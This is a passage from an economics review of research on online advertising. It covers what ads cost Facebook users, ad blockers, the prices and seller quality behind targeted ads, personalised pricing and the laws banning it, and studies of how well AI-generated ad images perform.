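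That is about six times the largest loss within Brynjolfsson and colleagues' confidence interval. The samples differ, and one figure is an average while the other is a median, but the difference in method matters more. Goodman and colleagues treat the lost time as a sign that ads are unpleasant, but someone who clicks on an ad and leaves to buy shoes also spends less time on Facebook, and may be glad to have seen the ad. Asking people how much money they would accept to leave Facebook allows for such benefits, so it is probably the better guide to how users see the ads. Goodman and colleagues also worked for Meta in its antitrust case with the US Federal Trade Commission, and Meta commissioned the payment experiment, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's *Time-Based Competition Defines Digital Markets*.

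But willingness to accept may be slow to reflect a change in people's experience. In a preliminary draft, *The Welfare Effects of Ad-Blocking*, Lin, Cheyre and Acquisti (2024) asked people with ad blockers how much they would need to be paid to remove them for four weeks, and people without blockers how much they would need to be paid to install one. The median answer was $20 in both groups. Some of this must reflect real differences in taste, but it also suggests that people want to be paid to change what they are used to.

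The researchers then randomly assigned people who had named a price of about $20 or less either to switch or to carry on as before, and 370 finished the study. Those who installed a blocker reported less regret about recent purchases (by 0.35 standard deviations) and fewer negative feelings (by 0.39), but the payment they wanted for using a blocker did not change significantly. Many who had removed a blocker left it off after the payments ended, apparently out of habit, even though removal had, if anything, made them less satisfied with browsing and shopping. The regret result needs replication, because the study tested many outcomes and 31 of the 108 people assigned to install a blocker did not finish, compared with 9 of 113 in their control group.

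Network effects make Facebook's $32 value hard to interpret. Someone who leaves alone loses touch with friends who stay, and might accept much less money to leave if everyone left together. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) estimates from experiments with college students that TikTok and Instagram benefit users by the standard measure, but make them worse off once the harm to people who stay off the platforms is counted. The comparison between Facebook's ads and no-ads groups largely avoids this problem, since both groups would lose the same contact with friends by leaving. However, the $32 value does not show that users gain $32 from Facebook's existence, so it is a poor basis for calling a $3 cost trivial.

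Privacy is largely missing from these estimates. Facebook went on collecting data about the participants whose ads Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues swapped, and the researchers had not told participants that the study was about ads, so they had no privacy gain to value. The researchers still read their result as a sign that targeting does users little harm, whatever people say about privacy. *A Privacy Budgeting Framework for Online Experimentation* (2026) summarises work by Tesary Lin (2022), who found that people value the economic benefits of targeted ads but also dislike being targeted in itself. A fair test would have to stop the tracking and tell people that it had stopped.

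Like most experiments, these also miss any effect of ads on market-wide prices. People in the no-ads group still use a Facebook that other people's ads pay for, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their result as the effect of one person no longer seeing ads while everyone else still does. We need separate evidence on what people buy because of ads and what they pay, because an overpriced purchase may not change someone's opinion of Facebook, especially if they never realise they overpaid or they blame the shop.

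### Would users rather pay?

A subscription would let people avoid ads altogether. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues used their results to simulate three versions of Facebook: the present one, an ad-free one that charges everybody a fee, and one that lets users choose between ads and a fee. Meta has introduced this choice in Europe, where regulators have disputed its terms.

In the simulation, Facebook earned similar profits from ads and compulsory subscriptions, but users were better off with ads. Many people left rather than pay, which also made Facebook less useful to those who stayed. When users could choose, about 17% paid to avoid ads, and total profits and consumer surplus barely changed.

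In the simulation, targeting mattered mainly for Facebook's profits, because it lets the company charge advertisers different prices for different audiences. Most of the loss to users came from having to pay the fee, and much less from losing well-matched ads. On these estimates, a free Facebook with untargeted ads would leave users only a little worse off than they are now, even before counting any gain in privacy.

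The comparison with subscriptions depends heavily on an assumption about what people would pay to stay on Facebook. The researchers never charged anyone a fee. They estimated what people would pay by multiplying the amount they would accept to leave by 0.05, based on the median gap in earlier research. Someone who wants $50 to leave for four weeks would pay only $2.50 to stay. People do often demand far more to give something up than they would pay to get it, but a ratio this low makes it much more likely that a fee drives users away. If the true ratio were 0.5, the same person would pay $25, and subscriptions could look much better for Facebook. The simulation also holds the quality of posts fixed, although a service funded by subscriptions might have less reason to promote divisive posts that keep people scrolling.

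### Trials of targeting itself

Two newer trials vary personalisation more directly. Farronato (2026) registered one, *Experience and the Demand for Ad Personalization*, with three co-investigators. They planned to collect usable data from about 1,500 people in the US between February and April 2026. A browser extension can turn ad personalisation on or off for each person on Google, Meta and Amazon. The researchers first tell participants which setting they have, since many may not know, and then ask how much money they would accept to switch to the setting they like less. They offer a random 40% of participants $25 to do so for two weeks. Afterwards, everyone states their preference again, which should show whether people have informed views about personalised ads or stick with what they know. The registry entry lists no results.

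Acquisti, Cheyre and Firullo (2026), in *Advertising and the Cost of Search*, compare three groups over three months: people who see no display ads, people who see only contextual ads because an extension blocks tracking, and people who browse as usual. This design is closer to a real ban on targeting than swapping ads between users. The researchers will measure how much searching and time a purchase takes, and how satisfied people are with it. They registered the analysis in August 2026 and list an end date of May 2027. With 400 people planned per group, they can reliably detect only large changes in some outcomes. For example, the share of product searches that end in a purchase would have to rise from about 7% to 10% for them to detect it reliably.

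## Do targeted ads lead buyers to better products or to higher prices?

Facebook users clicked less when Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues replaced the ads picked for them with ads meant for other people, so targeting finds products that interest people more. But people also click on ads for badly made or overpriced products, so to tell whether an ad helped the buyer, we have to compare the product with others the buyer could have found.

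### The advertised product and its rivals

*Behavioral advertising and consumer welfare* (Schnadower Mustri, Adjerid and Acquisti, 2022) compares products in targeted ads with competing products found through search. US participants visited three websites, picked at random from 129 that show targeted ads, and copied the link behind the first ad they saw for a physical product. Research assistants then searched Google for competing products and took one from the unpaid results. About a week later, each participant rated up to nine products in random order: three from their own ads, three competitors from search, and three from ads that other participants had seen.

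The researchers repeated the study a year later, and Jiang summarised both rounds for a US Federal Trade Commission conference in 2024, in *Discussion "Behavioral Advertising and Consumer Welfare"*. The first round covered 477 people and 2,056 products, and the second covered 493 people and 2,370 products. Products in ads cost 8.5% more on average than comparable products from search in the first round, and 25% more in the second. On a $44 product, those differences are about $4 and $11.

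A higher price may reflect a better product. Participants expected the advertised products to be of slightly higher quality, perhaps because they knew the brands better, although they thought the competitors' prices were fairer. Comparing prices for the same model rules out differences in product quality. In the 2022 draft, which counted 487 people and 1,169 ads in the first study, 609 of the advertised products were available from other sellers in exactly the same model. The advertised price was 7.9% above the cheapest offer on the first page of search results, but 7.75% below the average offer there. If the other sellers charged $100 on average, the advertised price would be about $92 and the cheapest about $85.

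In their 2023 abstract, Schnadower Mustri and colleagues describe this result as higher prices for identical products, which is true only for a shopper who would have found the cheapest offer. The first page of results had nearly five other sellers on average, and almost any single offer, advertised or not, will cost more than the cheapest of five. For identical goods, the ad was a better deal than the typical search result. The higher average price in ads therefore probably comes more from which products sellers advertise than from a markup on the same product. The other 560 advertised products had only one seller, so buyers could not check the price of the same item elsewhere.

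### Who is selling?

The evidence on sellers is more worrying. According to *Online Ads Are Serving Us Lousy, Overpriced Goods*, advertised products were more than twice as likely as those in search results to come from sellers with poor grades from the Better Business Bureau, a US organisation that grades companies from A+ to F. Many more of the sellers in ads had an F. Yet customer reviews on SiteJabber differed very little, averaging 3.41 stars out of five for sellers in ads and 3.53 for those in search results. Most advertised sellers seem to be about as good as the others, but a minority are very bad, and buyers who end up with one can lose everything they paid.

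Sellers in ads were also smaller. The typical website in the search results had about seven times as many monthly visits as the typical website in the ads, and the 20 most common sites supplied half of all search results but only 35% of the ads. This supports the informative view that ads help entrants. But ads are just as open to sellers that search engines may have good reason to rank low.

Buyers cannot easily tell these sellers apart. In the first study, participants' willingness to buy barely changed when they learned which website sold the product. In the second, participants also saw the seller's ratings and were more willing to buy from the better-rated sellers, as Price (2023) reports in *Is behavioral advertising good for consumers?*, written for a publishers' trade body. A platform could show such ratings beside its ads without collecting more data about the viewer.

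### Why a relevant ad can be a poor offer

Participants found products from their own ads more relevant than random ones, but still not very relevant. Competing products from search were about equally relevant, so most of the ads' advantage came from choosing the right type of product. In the second study, Schnadower Mustri and colleagues found that even this advantage disappeared once they accounted for what people had already searched for. Someone who spent an evening comparing tents may see tent ads the next day, after doing much of the searching that the ads should have saved. The ads might still help by showing a lower price or reminding the person to buy.

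A platform can also predict correctly that someone wants a tent and still show them an expensive one. Suppose two shops buy the same tent for $50. Shop A sells it for $80 and shop B for $70, so A can spend up to $30 on advertising per sale and B up to $20. If each shop's ad leads 0.1% of viewers to buy, A can bid up to $30 per thousand views and B up to $20. B can outbid A only if its lower price raises its sale rate above 0.15%. But viewers see one ad at a time, so many will not know that B charges $10 less. The quality scores that platforms add to bids could correct for this only if they accounted for other shops' prices.

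Schnadower Mustri and colleagues suggest a related explanation, which they thought of after seeing their results. In Varian's *A Model of Sales* (1980), some shoppers compare prices and others do not. If people who buy through display ads compare less, sellers who depend on those ads can charge more. Small sellers may also have higher costs than large ones that buy in bulk. The studies do not test either explanation.

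The researchers also estimated consumer surplus from participants' answers. They used a standard formula for the expected surplus when a person can either buy a product or buy nothing:

expected surplus = ln(1 + e^*V*) ÷ *α*

Here *V* measures how attractive the product is compared with buying nothing, given its price, perceived quality, relevance and familiarity, and *α* is how much *V* falls when the price rises by a dollar. If *α* were 0.1, a product with a *V* of −2 would have an expected surplus of $1.27, and one with a *V* of −3 would have $0.49. Both figures are small because the person would probably buy neither product. In the second study, random products gave the least surplus, and search results gave slightly more than ads once the researchers accounted for seller quality.

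Nobody in these studies had to buy anything, so the estimates depend on what people said they would do. They also leave out the time it takes to search. *Economic Rationales for Regulating Behavioral Ads* (Moradi, Cheyre and Acquisti, 2026), a review of the evidence, notes that the search time ads save might offset their higher prices. Many people would gladly pay an extra $4 on a $44 product to skip the search, but saving time is a weaker reason to buy from an F-rated seller.

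The comparison with search also cannot isolate the effect of targeting. The random products came from other participants' targeted ads, so by design their prices and sellers were the same on average as those in participants' own targeted ads. Contextual ads on the same websites might have shown equally expensive products from the same bad sellers. The results are a good reason to check a display ad before buying, but they do not show that banning targeting would lead people to better offers.

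Some of the ads may not have been well targeted. Of the 487 people in the 2022 draft, 385 had used an ad blocker, an opt-out or another privacy tool, which may have left advertisers with less data about them. Both studies covered only display ads in Chrome on desktop computers, and took place before platforms began using LLMs to choose ads. Results could differ for ads on Facebook, Amazon or phones.

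### Shopping with the ads removed

Another approach is to remove ads and see how people shop. In a laboratory experiment for *The Impact of Ad-Blockers on Product Search and Purchase Behavior*, Frik, Haviland and Acquisti (2020) had 212 participants search for products online and choose what to buy, with real money at stake. Blocking contextual ads, such as those beside search results, had no statistically significant effect on the prices people paid, the time they spent searching or their satisfaction with what they chose. The experiment included no targeted ads and could have missed a modest effect because of its size, but it suggests that contextual ads, the usual alternative, neither helped nor harmed these shoppers much.

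Lin and colleagues tested ad blockers in everyday life, where most people see both kinds of ad. People who installed a blocker had less purchase regret, and people who removed one became less satisfied with their recent purchases, by 0.37 standard deviations. Both results suggest that ads make purchases worse, but neither is very certain. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.69 standard deviations to a fall of 0.01 for regret, and from a fall of 0.77 to a rise of 0.03 for satisfaction.

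The survey questions also covered things people had bought offline, and participants knew whether they had a blocker. Those who installed one reported fewer negative feelings in general, so a better mood may have made them less critical of their purchases. They also agreed half a standard deviation less with positive statements about online advertising, such as that it saves them time. People without blockers had started out with the more favourable view of ads.

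Acquisti co-authored the product comparison and both ad-blocking experiments, so evidence from other researchers is especially useful. In *The Impact of Ad-blockers on Online Consumer Behavior*, Todri (2021) studied people's browsing and purchase records. The data included purchases by more than 90,000 US consumers, and about 10% of the web users studied installed a blocker during the period, according to the ARF, an advertising research organisation. In a difference-in-differences comparison with other users, people spent less after installing a blocker, and the fall was larger for brands that were new to them.

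Lin and colleagues found no significant change in spending, but they had far fewer participants and asked them only to choose a range, such as $50 to $100 a week. Smaller changes can be detected in Todri's data. However, people in those data chose when to install a blocker, and some may have done so when they were trying to shop less. Even if the blocker caused the fall in spending, people may have missed useful products or avoided purchases they would have regretted. Lin and colleagues' regret result slightly favours the second explanation.

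Ad blockers remove contextual and targeted ads together, so studies of them cannot isolate the effect of targeting. Apple's 2021 limit on tracking is a better test because it reduced the data available for targeting but left the ads in place. Moradi and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Bian and co-authors, who found that the change substantially reduced fraud complaints to US consumer agencies. This suggests that tracking can expose people to dishonest sellers or other fraudsters, but it is weak evidence about prices or quality in ordinary purchases.

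### A trial that separates targeting from advertising

The trial that Acquisti, Cheyre and Firullo registered in August 2026, *Advertising and the Cost of Search*, can separate the effect of targeting from the effect of advertising itself. Comparing its targeted-ad and contextual-ad groups measures the effect of targeting, and comparing each of them with the ad-free group measures the effect of advertising.

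The researchers start timing when someone first uses the search box on a shop's website and follow that person until they buy a matching product or the three months end. They count the searches, the shops visited and the minutes spent browsing. They measure minutes separately from days because a purchase that takes four days could involve twenty minutes of browsing or four hours.

The researchers also record whether the idea of buying came from an ad. If someone clicks on an ad for a shop and starts a search there within thirty minutes, they class the search as "ad-originated". This matters for consumer welfare because a quick purchase clearly benefits someone who already wanted a tent, but less clearly benefits someone who had no interest in camping until the ad appeared.

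The main weakness of the time measure is that it leaves out purchases made without a search box, which the researchers report separately. A good ad may lead a buyer straight to the right product, so the measure could miss the benefit that the industry claims for targeting. A longer search is also not always worse, because someone who visits two more shops may find a lower price. The trial's secondary outcomes are therefore important too. They include the prices people pay, the share of items they return and how often they buy from shops that are new to them. The researchers can also compare each person's purchases with their orders from the three months before the trial.

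The trial builds on a broader project that Acquisti and Cheyre (2025) registered as *An Experimental Infrastructure to Investigate the Impact of Online Tracking*, with the same three conditions and planned sample size. The project's software collects prices and sellers' names from purchase confirmation emails, and participants report in surveys how satisfied they are with what they bought. These data could show whether targeting leads people to worse sellers when they spend their own money. Neither registration includes results. When the researchers registered the search analysis in August 2026, they had looked only at summary statistics and at exploratory results from part of the sample.

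## Are personal data used to charge people different prices?

Personalised pricing, which critics call surveillance pricing, means using data about a person to set their price or discount. It overlaps with targeted advertising because a company can use the same data to choose an ad, a discount or a price. For example, a targeted coupon both advertises a product and gives the recipient a lower price than other customers.

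The *Surveillance Pricing 6(b) Study* (2025), by staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), describes how a pharmacy could infer that its regular customers will buy a weight-loss supplement anyway, and send a discount code only to people who rarely buy it. The listed price stays the same for everyone, but the regular customers pay more than people who use the code. This kind of pricing can use the same technology as personalised advertising, because browser cookies that record how someone responds to an ad can also record how they respond to a product on a shop's website.

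### Personal prices for the ten buyers

In the earlier market of ten buyers, five people valued a product at $10 and five at $6, it cost nothing to make, and a single price of $6 left buyers a surplus of $20. Suppose everyone sees an ad, so ad costs stay the same throughout and we can ignore them. If the seller knows who is who, it charges the high valuers $10 and the others $6. Everyone still buys, but the seller takes the whole $20. (Targeted ads with a single price also removed this surplus, and they left five people without the product as well.)

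The result changes if the low valuers would pay only $4. A single price of $4 would bring in $40 and a single price of $10 would bring in $50, so the seller charges $10 and five people go without. With personal prices of $10 and $4, those five can buy, the high valuers pay what they paid before, and revenue rises to $70. The seller gets all of the extra $20, because the new buyers pay what the product is worth to them. Real sellers have to guess what each buyer would pay, and if this one guessed too low and charged the new buyers $3, they would gain $1 each.

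*Personalised Pricing* (2025) concludes that charging people different prices can raise the combined welfare of buyers and sellers only if it significantly increases sales by reaching people who were not being served. Even then, the buyers who care least about price often pay more.

Researchers rarely know what each buyer would have paid, but they can narrow the possibilities using prices and sales from before and after a change. *Price Discrimination and Revealed Consumer Welfare* (2026) calculates the largest and smallest changes in consumer surplus that fit such data. In the first example above, the same ten people buy and five of them pay $4 more, so buyers lose $20. In the second, the new buyers refused to pay $10 but accepted $4, so each gained between nothing and $6. The seller's original choice of price narrows this range. If all five had valued the product at $9, the seller would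 have charged everyone $9 and earned $90 instead of $50.

### When a rival has the data too

A seller with competitors cannot simply charge people the most they would pay. The technology trade body CCIA relies on this point in *Personalized Pricing Is Good, Actually* (2026), which cites a model by Thisse and Vives (1988) in which personalised prices make rivals compete harder.

Suppose shops A and B sell similar products that cost them nothing, and everyone buys from one of the two. Tastes are spread evenly, from people who would pay $10 more for A's product than for B's to people who would pay $10 more for B's. If each shop sets a single price, both charge $10. A shop that cut its price by $1 would win only another 5% of the market, which isn't enough to make up for earning $1 less on every sale.

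Now suppose both shops know everyone's tastes. B can cut its price almost to zero for someone who prefers A by $4, so A can charge that person only about $4. Someone with no preference pays almost nothing. Prices now range from $0 to $10, and the average halves to $5.

In the third case, only A has the data. B posts one price for everybody, and A then makes each person an offer just good enough to beat it. B's best price is $5, and A wins three quarters of the market.

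| Who can set personal prices | Average price | Highest price | A's revenue per person in the market | B's revenue per person in the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither shop | $10 | $10 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Only A | $6.88 | $15 | $5.63 | $1.25 |
| Both shops | $5 | $10 | $2.50 | $2.50 |

Average prices fall in both cases with personal prices, but when only A has the data, a quarter of buyers pay more than $10 and B loses three quarters of its revenue. If B closes, A becomes a monopolist that knows what everyone will pay. Personalised pricing is therefore more likely to help buyers when rivals have similar data, and it could strengthen a firm that has much more data than its rivals.

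The example also assumes that everyone sees both offers and buys something. CCIA cites a more recent paper by Rhodes and Zhou (2024), which finds that personalised pricing by competing firms can benefit consumers in markets where nearly everyone buys. Nearly everyone buys groceries, but a shopper who receives one store's private coupon may never learn what another store would have offered.

### A pricing experiment

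In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, Dubé and Misra (2017) tested personalised pricing at ZipRecruiter, a large online job-listing site whose customers were employers rather than ordinary shoppers. They showed customers randomly chosen prices and used machine learning to estimate how different customers responded. They then ran a second experiment to check the model's predictions.

The table sets both profit and consumer surplus at 100 under the firm's original price. The surplus figure for the best single price follows from the 23% and 47% declines that Dubé and Misra report.

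| Pricing | Profit | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Original single price | 100 | 100 |
| Most profitable single price | 155 | about 69 |
| Personal prices | 186 | 53 |

About two thirds of the fall in consumer surplus came from raising the single price charged to everyone, before any personalisation. The random price test showed that the firm had been charging less than it profitably could. A ban on personalised pricing would not prevent that part of the loss.

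In Dubé and Misra's study, personal prices raised profit by 19% and cut total consumer surplus by 23% compared with the most profitable single price, yet more than 60% of customers paid less. Consumers can be worse off overall even when most of them pay less. For example, if six people save $10 each and four pay $20 more each, the group is $20 worse off. Dubé and Misra also found that total welfare can still rise under measures that give extra weight to people who start with less. CCIA quotes the 60% figure in its defence of personalised pricing but does not mention the 23% fall.

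*Personalised Pricing* argues that surplus generally moves from buyers to sellers as prices are more closely tailored. In Dubé and Misra's simulations, however, more detailed data lowered consumer surplus over some ranges and raised it over others. A rule that removed only some of the data could therefore leave customers worse off. Their experiment covered a single firm, so it doesn't show what would happen if its rivals also set personalised prices.

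### What do pricing companies sell?

It is much harder to find out how many companies set personal prices. The FTC began in July 2024 by ordering eight firms that sell pricing tools to provide information. Its staff study drew on documents from six of them, including Mastercard, Accenture and McKinsey. Together, the six had at least 250 clients, including grocery stores, clothing shops and online casinos. Their tools could use a person's location, past purchases, mouse movements and the items left in an online basket. Several firms told clients to expect revenue growth of 2–5%, and several claimed that profit margins would rise by 1–4% or 1–4 percentage points, depending on the firm's measure.

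Some tools change the order of products instead of their prices. In one of the FTC's examples, a shop identifies someone as a new parent and puts expensive baby thermometers on the first page of their search results. The parent may pay more even though every thermometer costs the same for everyone. (Chatbots that recommend products could do this too.)

The figure of 250 clients does not show how many companies set personal prices, because some clients sell only to other businesses and some tools set one price for a whole group of stores. The revenue and margin figures come from firms that sell the tools, and some of those firms denied that their tools set individual prices. The FTC used only hypothetical examples in the study, citing its duty to protect companies' confidential information.

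Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC at the time, nevertheless said that retailers "frequently" used personal information to set tailored prices. Two of the five commissioners voted against releasing the study. Ferguson (2025), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, objected that the staff had published early impressions and hypothetical cases instead of "robust factual findings". That criticism seems fair on prices. The study shows that companies can buy tools that turn personal data into prices and discounts, but not how often companies use the tools for this or what shoppers pay as a result.

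### The Instacart tests

The best-known investigation of actual prices concerned Instacart, a US grocery delivery company. *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), by the economic think tank Groundwork Collaborative with Consumer Reports and the journalism organisation More Perfect Union, reports five tests with 437 volunteers in September 2025. The volunteers in each test added the same 18 to 20 items from the same store to their baskets at the same time and sent in screenshots of the prices. The researchers could use the results from 193 volunteers.

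About 74% of the items had more than one price. Where prices differed, the highest was 13% above the lowest on average, and the gap reached 23% for some items. A dozen eggs at one Safeway in Washington, D.C. cost between $3.99 and $4.79. Basket totals varied by about 7% on average. At a Safeway in Seattle, some people saw a total of $114.34 and others saw $123.93.

The researchers found that age, income, gender, race and past use of Instacart made no statistically significant difference to the prices people saw. This fits Instacart's account that it assigned customers to price groups at random and used no personal data to set item prices. A sample of 193 could miss small effects, and the researchers did not have shopping histories for the Safeway tests. But on the available evidence, the prices varied at random, so this was not personalised pricing as the term is used here.

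Groundwork Collaborative estimated that the price differences could cost a household of four about $1,200 a year, roughly 7% of the $17,424 that Instacart says such a household spends on groceries. Instacart was right to dispute the figure, because a household would lose that much only if it were always put in a high-price group while another household was always put in a low-price one. If households were repeatedly assigned to groups at random, the high and low prices would mostly cancel out.

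Random tests can still harm shoppers later by showing retailers where they can raise prices for everyone, as happened in Dubé and Misra's experiment. Instacart says retailers can also learn where a price cut would increase sales. Its marketing promised retailers 1–3% more sales and a 2–5% increase in the extra profit from each additional sale. Neither figure shows whether average prices rose or fell.

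Instacart had offered the price tests to retailers since 2023. It ended them on 22 December 2025, according to Associated Press' *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025). Two families who shop at the same store at the same time should now see the same item prices, but Instacart still offers promotions and discounts, including ones that brands pay for. It had told the investigators that those brands "may use behavioral data" to decide on discounts. Instacart's documents also describe offers that depend on whether a customer is new or lives near a competing store. The clearest sign of personalisation at Instacart is therefore in its discounts, which the price tests were not designed to study.

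### Prices that depend on location

There is better evidence that some prices have depended on the shopper's location. *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026) describes a reporter who changed a web browser's location and found that hotel booking sites charged people in San Francisco more than people in Phoenix for the same New York rooms.

In another case, the retailer Target's app showed a 55-inch television at $499 or $599 depending on whether the shopper was inside a store or in its car park. Kim (2026), in *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data*, says the lower price appeared inside the store, but Smalley says a lawsuit accused Target of showing lower prices in the car park. Target paid $5 million to settle that lawsuit in 2022.

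These cases used only one piece of data about the shopper, and everyone in the same place may have seen the same price. That falls short of estimating what each person will pay. A whistleblower from a ride-hailing company has alleged a practice closer to this, saying that its app charged people more when their phone batteries were low. Many of the companies that critics accuse of surveillance pricing deny using it.

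In October 2026 the FTC ordered nine companies, including Uber, DoorDash, Walmart and Target, to explain how they use personal data to set prices and pay. Because these companies deal with consumers directly, their answers could fill the main gap in the 2025 study. Outside researchers could also run a test, for example by creating accounts that differ only in purchase history and shopping repeatedly with each. If random price tests explained the price differences, no type of account would consistently pay more.

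### From disclosure to bans

Lawmakers have begun to act without this evidence. In 2025 New York State started with a disclosure rule, the Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, which requires companies that set personal prices, with some exemptions, to display the notice "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". Groundwork Collaborative points out that shoppers can't learn from the notice which data the company used or whether the data raised or lowered the price. A shopper who sees the notice next to a $40 pair of shoes can't tell whether other people are paying $30 or $50.

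Maryland and Connecticut were the first states to pass bans. New York's legislature followed on 4 June 2026 with the One Fair Price Act. The act would stop companies from basing prices on data that could be traced to a person or device, such as browsing history, income or real-time location (Godoy, 2026, *New York passes bill banning prices based on personal data*). Companies could still change prices automatically for other reasons, but would have to disclose it. The bill needed Governor Kathy Hochul's signature, which she had not given by 13 November. Supporters worried that she might weaken its wording before signing it, which New York's procedures allow.

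New Jersey moved faster. Its governor signed a ban on 23 July 2026, according to ABC7 New York's *New law aims to make groceries more affordable in New Jersey* (2026).

The FTC has taken a narrower approach. On 19 August 2026 it proposed a policy statement on how it would apply existing consumer protection law to personalised pricing. Ferguson, by then the FTC's chairman, said that the agency had no authority to ban the practice in all circumstances but could act against companies that hid it. The FTC argues that people who see a listed price expect it to be the same for everyone, so a personal price can mislead them unless the seller tells them about it.

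The FTC's proposal would require sellers to disclose more than New York's notice does: that the price is personal, what it is based on and what type of data they used. WilmerHale's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing* (2026) quotes an example of a disclosure that would probably be enough, in which the seller says it estimated the customer's willingness to pay from earlier purchases made through the same account. The customer could then log out, correct a mistake or shop elsewhere. The FTC also warned that collecting or using personal data for pricing without telling people could itself break the law. The public had until 25 September to comment, according to DLA Piper's *FTC seeks comment on proposed enforcement policy statement regarding personalized pricing* (2026).

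Cities have gone further than the FTC. Seattle's ban, signed in October 2026, takes effect on 1 September 2027. It applies to grocery chains with at least 20 locations worldwide, according to the law firm Wiley's *Personalized Pricing Scrutiny Expands as FTC Previews Activity*. On 12 November, New York City's council voted 44–5 for a broader ban that covers most industries, online and in shops, with limited exceptions for credit and insurance. The city could fine a company up to $1,000 for each transaction that breaks the rule. Mayor Zohran Mamdani welcomed the vote.

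### Which discounts should remain legal?

Every one of these bans has to deal with discounts, because a discount for some people is a higher price for everyone else. In the earlier example of ten buyers who value the product at $10 or $6, the seller could list it at $10 and email a $4 coupon to the five who value it at $6. Each buyer would pay the same amount as under personal pricing, so a ban that allowed all discounts would achieve very little.

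The usual compromise is to allow discounts whose terms are public. New York State's bill would permit loyalty programme discounts and discounts for groups such as older people and teachers. Seattle allows conventional loyalty programmes and group discounts that are widely available. New York City protects "bona fide" discounts and rewards that are "legitimate and transparent", including buy-one-get-one-free deals and discounts for students and veterans.

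Loyalty programmes are the hardest case. A card that gives every member a free tenth coffee treats all members alike, but a programme can also use each member's purchase history to choose their coupons. Allowing those coupons lets shops continue to personalise prices, while banning them means some members lose savings. How regulators interpret words such as "conventional" and "bona fide" could matter as much as the bans themselves.

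Supporters of bans argue that shoppers have long benefited from being anonymous when sellers set prices. George Slover of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Smalley that personalised pricing takes this advantage away. Personalised prices also make it harder to compare shops, since a price from a friend or a review may not apply to you. And they give companies another reason to collect data. Schwartz (2026) criticises both this data collection and the resulting prices in *Yes to California's Bill to Ban Surveillance Pricing*.

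Many supporters also think disclosure is too weak. A notice does little to help someone who has no other shop to go to. Sam Levine, who heads New York City's consumer protection department, supported the city's ban, arguing that the state's notice and federal enforcement did not adequately address the harm. In *5 Ways the FTC Can Protect Americans* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a think tank, argued that the FTC should limit harmful uses of data and give people control over how companies use it in pricing.

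CCIA replies that a ban would mostly stop discounts, and that poorer shoppers would lose most because they tend to be more sensitive to price. Sicard and Singer, critics whom CCIA quotes, say these shoppers gain nothing if the seller charges them the most they would pay. Someone who values a dozen eggs at $2.65 and pays $2.65 is no better off for buying them. CCIA answers that sellers cannot estimate anyone's limit that precisely. A guess slightly too low costs a shop a few cents, while one slightly too high loses the sale, so a cautious shop will leave the buyer some of the gain.

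That is a good answer to Sicard and Singer, but it doesn't show that poorer people will get the discounts. Sellers want to offer discounts to shoppers who would otherwise go elsewhere, and those shoppers aren't necessarily poor. A shopper with a car and three supermarkets nearby can easily switch, so a store has good reason to send that person a coupon. A poorer shopper with no car and only one store within reach may get nothing. CCIA also notes that US food retailers keep only about 2% of sales as net profit, which suggests that they cannot overcharge everybody. But a store could earn 2% overall while charging the poorer shopper more than the one with a car.

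## Does generative AI make ads more effective, and who keeps the gain?

Several experiments have found that AI-made ads attract more clicks than ads by professional designers. But the largest comparison found no difference on average, and the limited evidence on sales suggests small effects. Even when an ad increases sales, the seller may not keep the extra profit, because a platform that auctions ad space can take much of it through higher ad prices.

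### Images made by AI

Lee, Todri and colleagues tested three kinds of ad in a laboratory and in a live campaign: images made by human experts, the same images edited by AI, and images made by AI from scratch. According to Compass Lexecon's *The Impact of Visual Generative AI on Advertising Effectiveness* (2025), fully generated ads raised the click-through rate (the share of views that lead to a click) by up to 19%, while edited ads did no better than the originals.

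The live campaign advertised beauty products on Google's network of websites and apps. Dataiads, a marketing vendor, reports click rates of 3.73% for the human-made ads and 4.44% for the fully generated ones, a relative gain of 19%. The test produced 4,026 clicks across ten conditions, or about 400 for each, so the true gain could be much smaller or larger.

The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* explains why editing may have failed. An AI that replaces only the background or a face has to fit the new material to the rest of the image, and viewers found the results less realistic. An AI that makes the whole image can create the composition, colours and perspective together. Viewers took in these ads more easily and responded more emotionally. The ads did best when the AI also redesigned the packaging, but a seller can honestly use such an ad only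 if it sells the product in that packaging.

INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026) reports a larger gain. Daviet and Nishimura built a system that generates background images, tests some of them on Instagram, and uses the results to predict which others will do well. In a campaign for an outdoor-activities company, its images averaged a click rate of 0.98%, compared with 0.65% for a professional designer's. AI images chosen only for their looks reached 0.78%, so about 60% of the system's lead came from the way it selected images. A designer with the same feedback might have closed part of the gap. Eighteen months later, without retraining, the AI images still led the company's newer human-made ads, but only by 3.38% to 3.24%.

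A different designer or product could have changed either result. *AI in disguise* (Exner, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025) reduced this problem by studying 202 advertisers on Taboola, a platform that places ads on news sites. Taboola released a free image generator in 2023, and some advertisers ran its images alongside their own. The researchers compared only ads that the same advertiser launched on the same day in the same campaign, a total of 4,633 ads.

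Within the same campaign, AI images had about the same click rate as human ones, at a tiny fraction of the cost. They did this well even though Taboola's tool used Stable Diffusion 2, an image model that is now several generations old. Across all of these ads, AI images had a higher click rate (0.76% against 0.65%), but that gap reflected differences between campaigns, some of which attract more clicks whatever images they use. According to PPC Land, the version of the study that Taboola announced in January 2026 covers more than 500 million ad views.

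### When viewers recognise AI

The average in the Taboola data combines gains for some AI images with losses for others. Exner and colleagues asked five people to rate each image on a scale from "definitely human-made" to "definitely AI-generated". They estimate that AI images rated definitely human-made got about 33% more clicks than human-made images with the same rating, while AI images rated definitely AI-generated got about 21% fewer clicks than human-made images with that rating.

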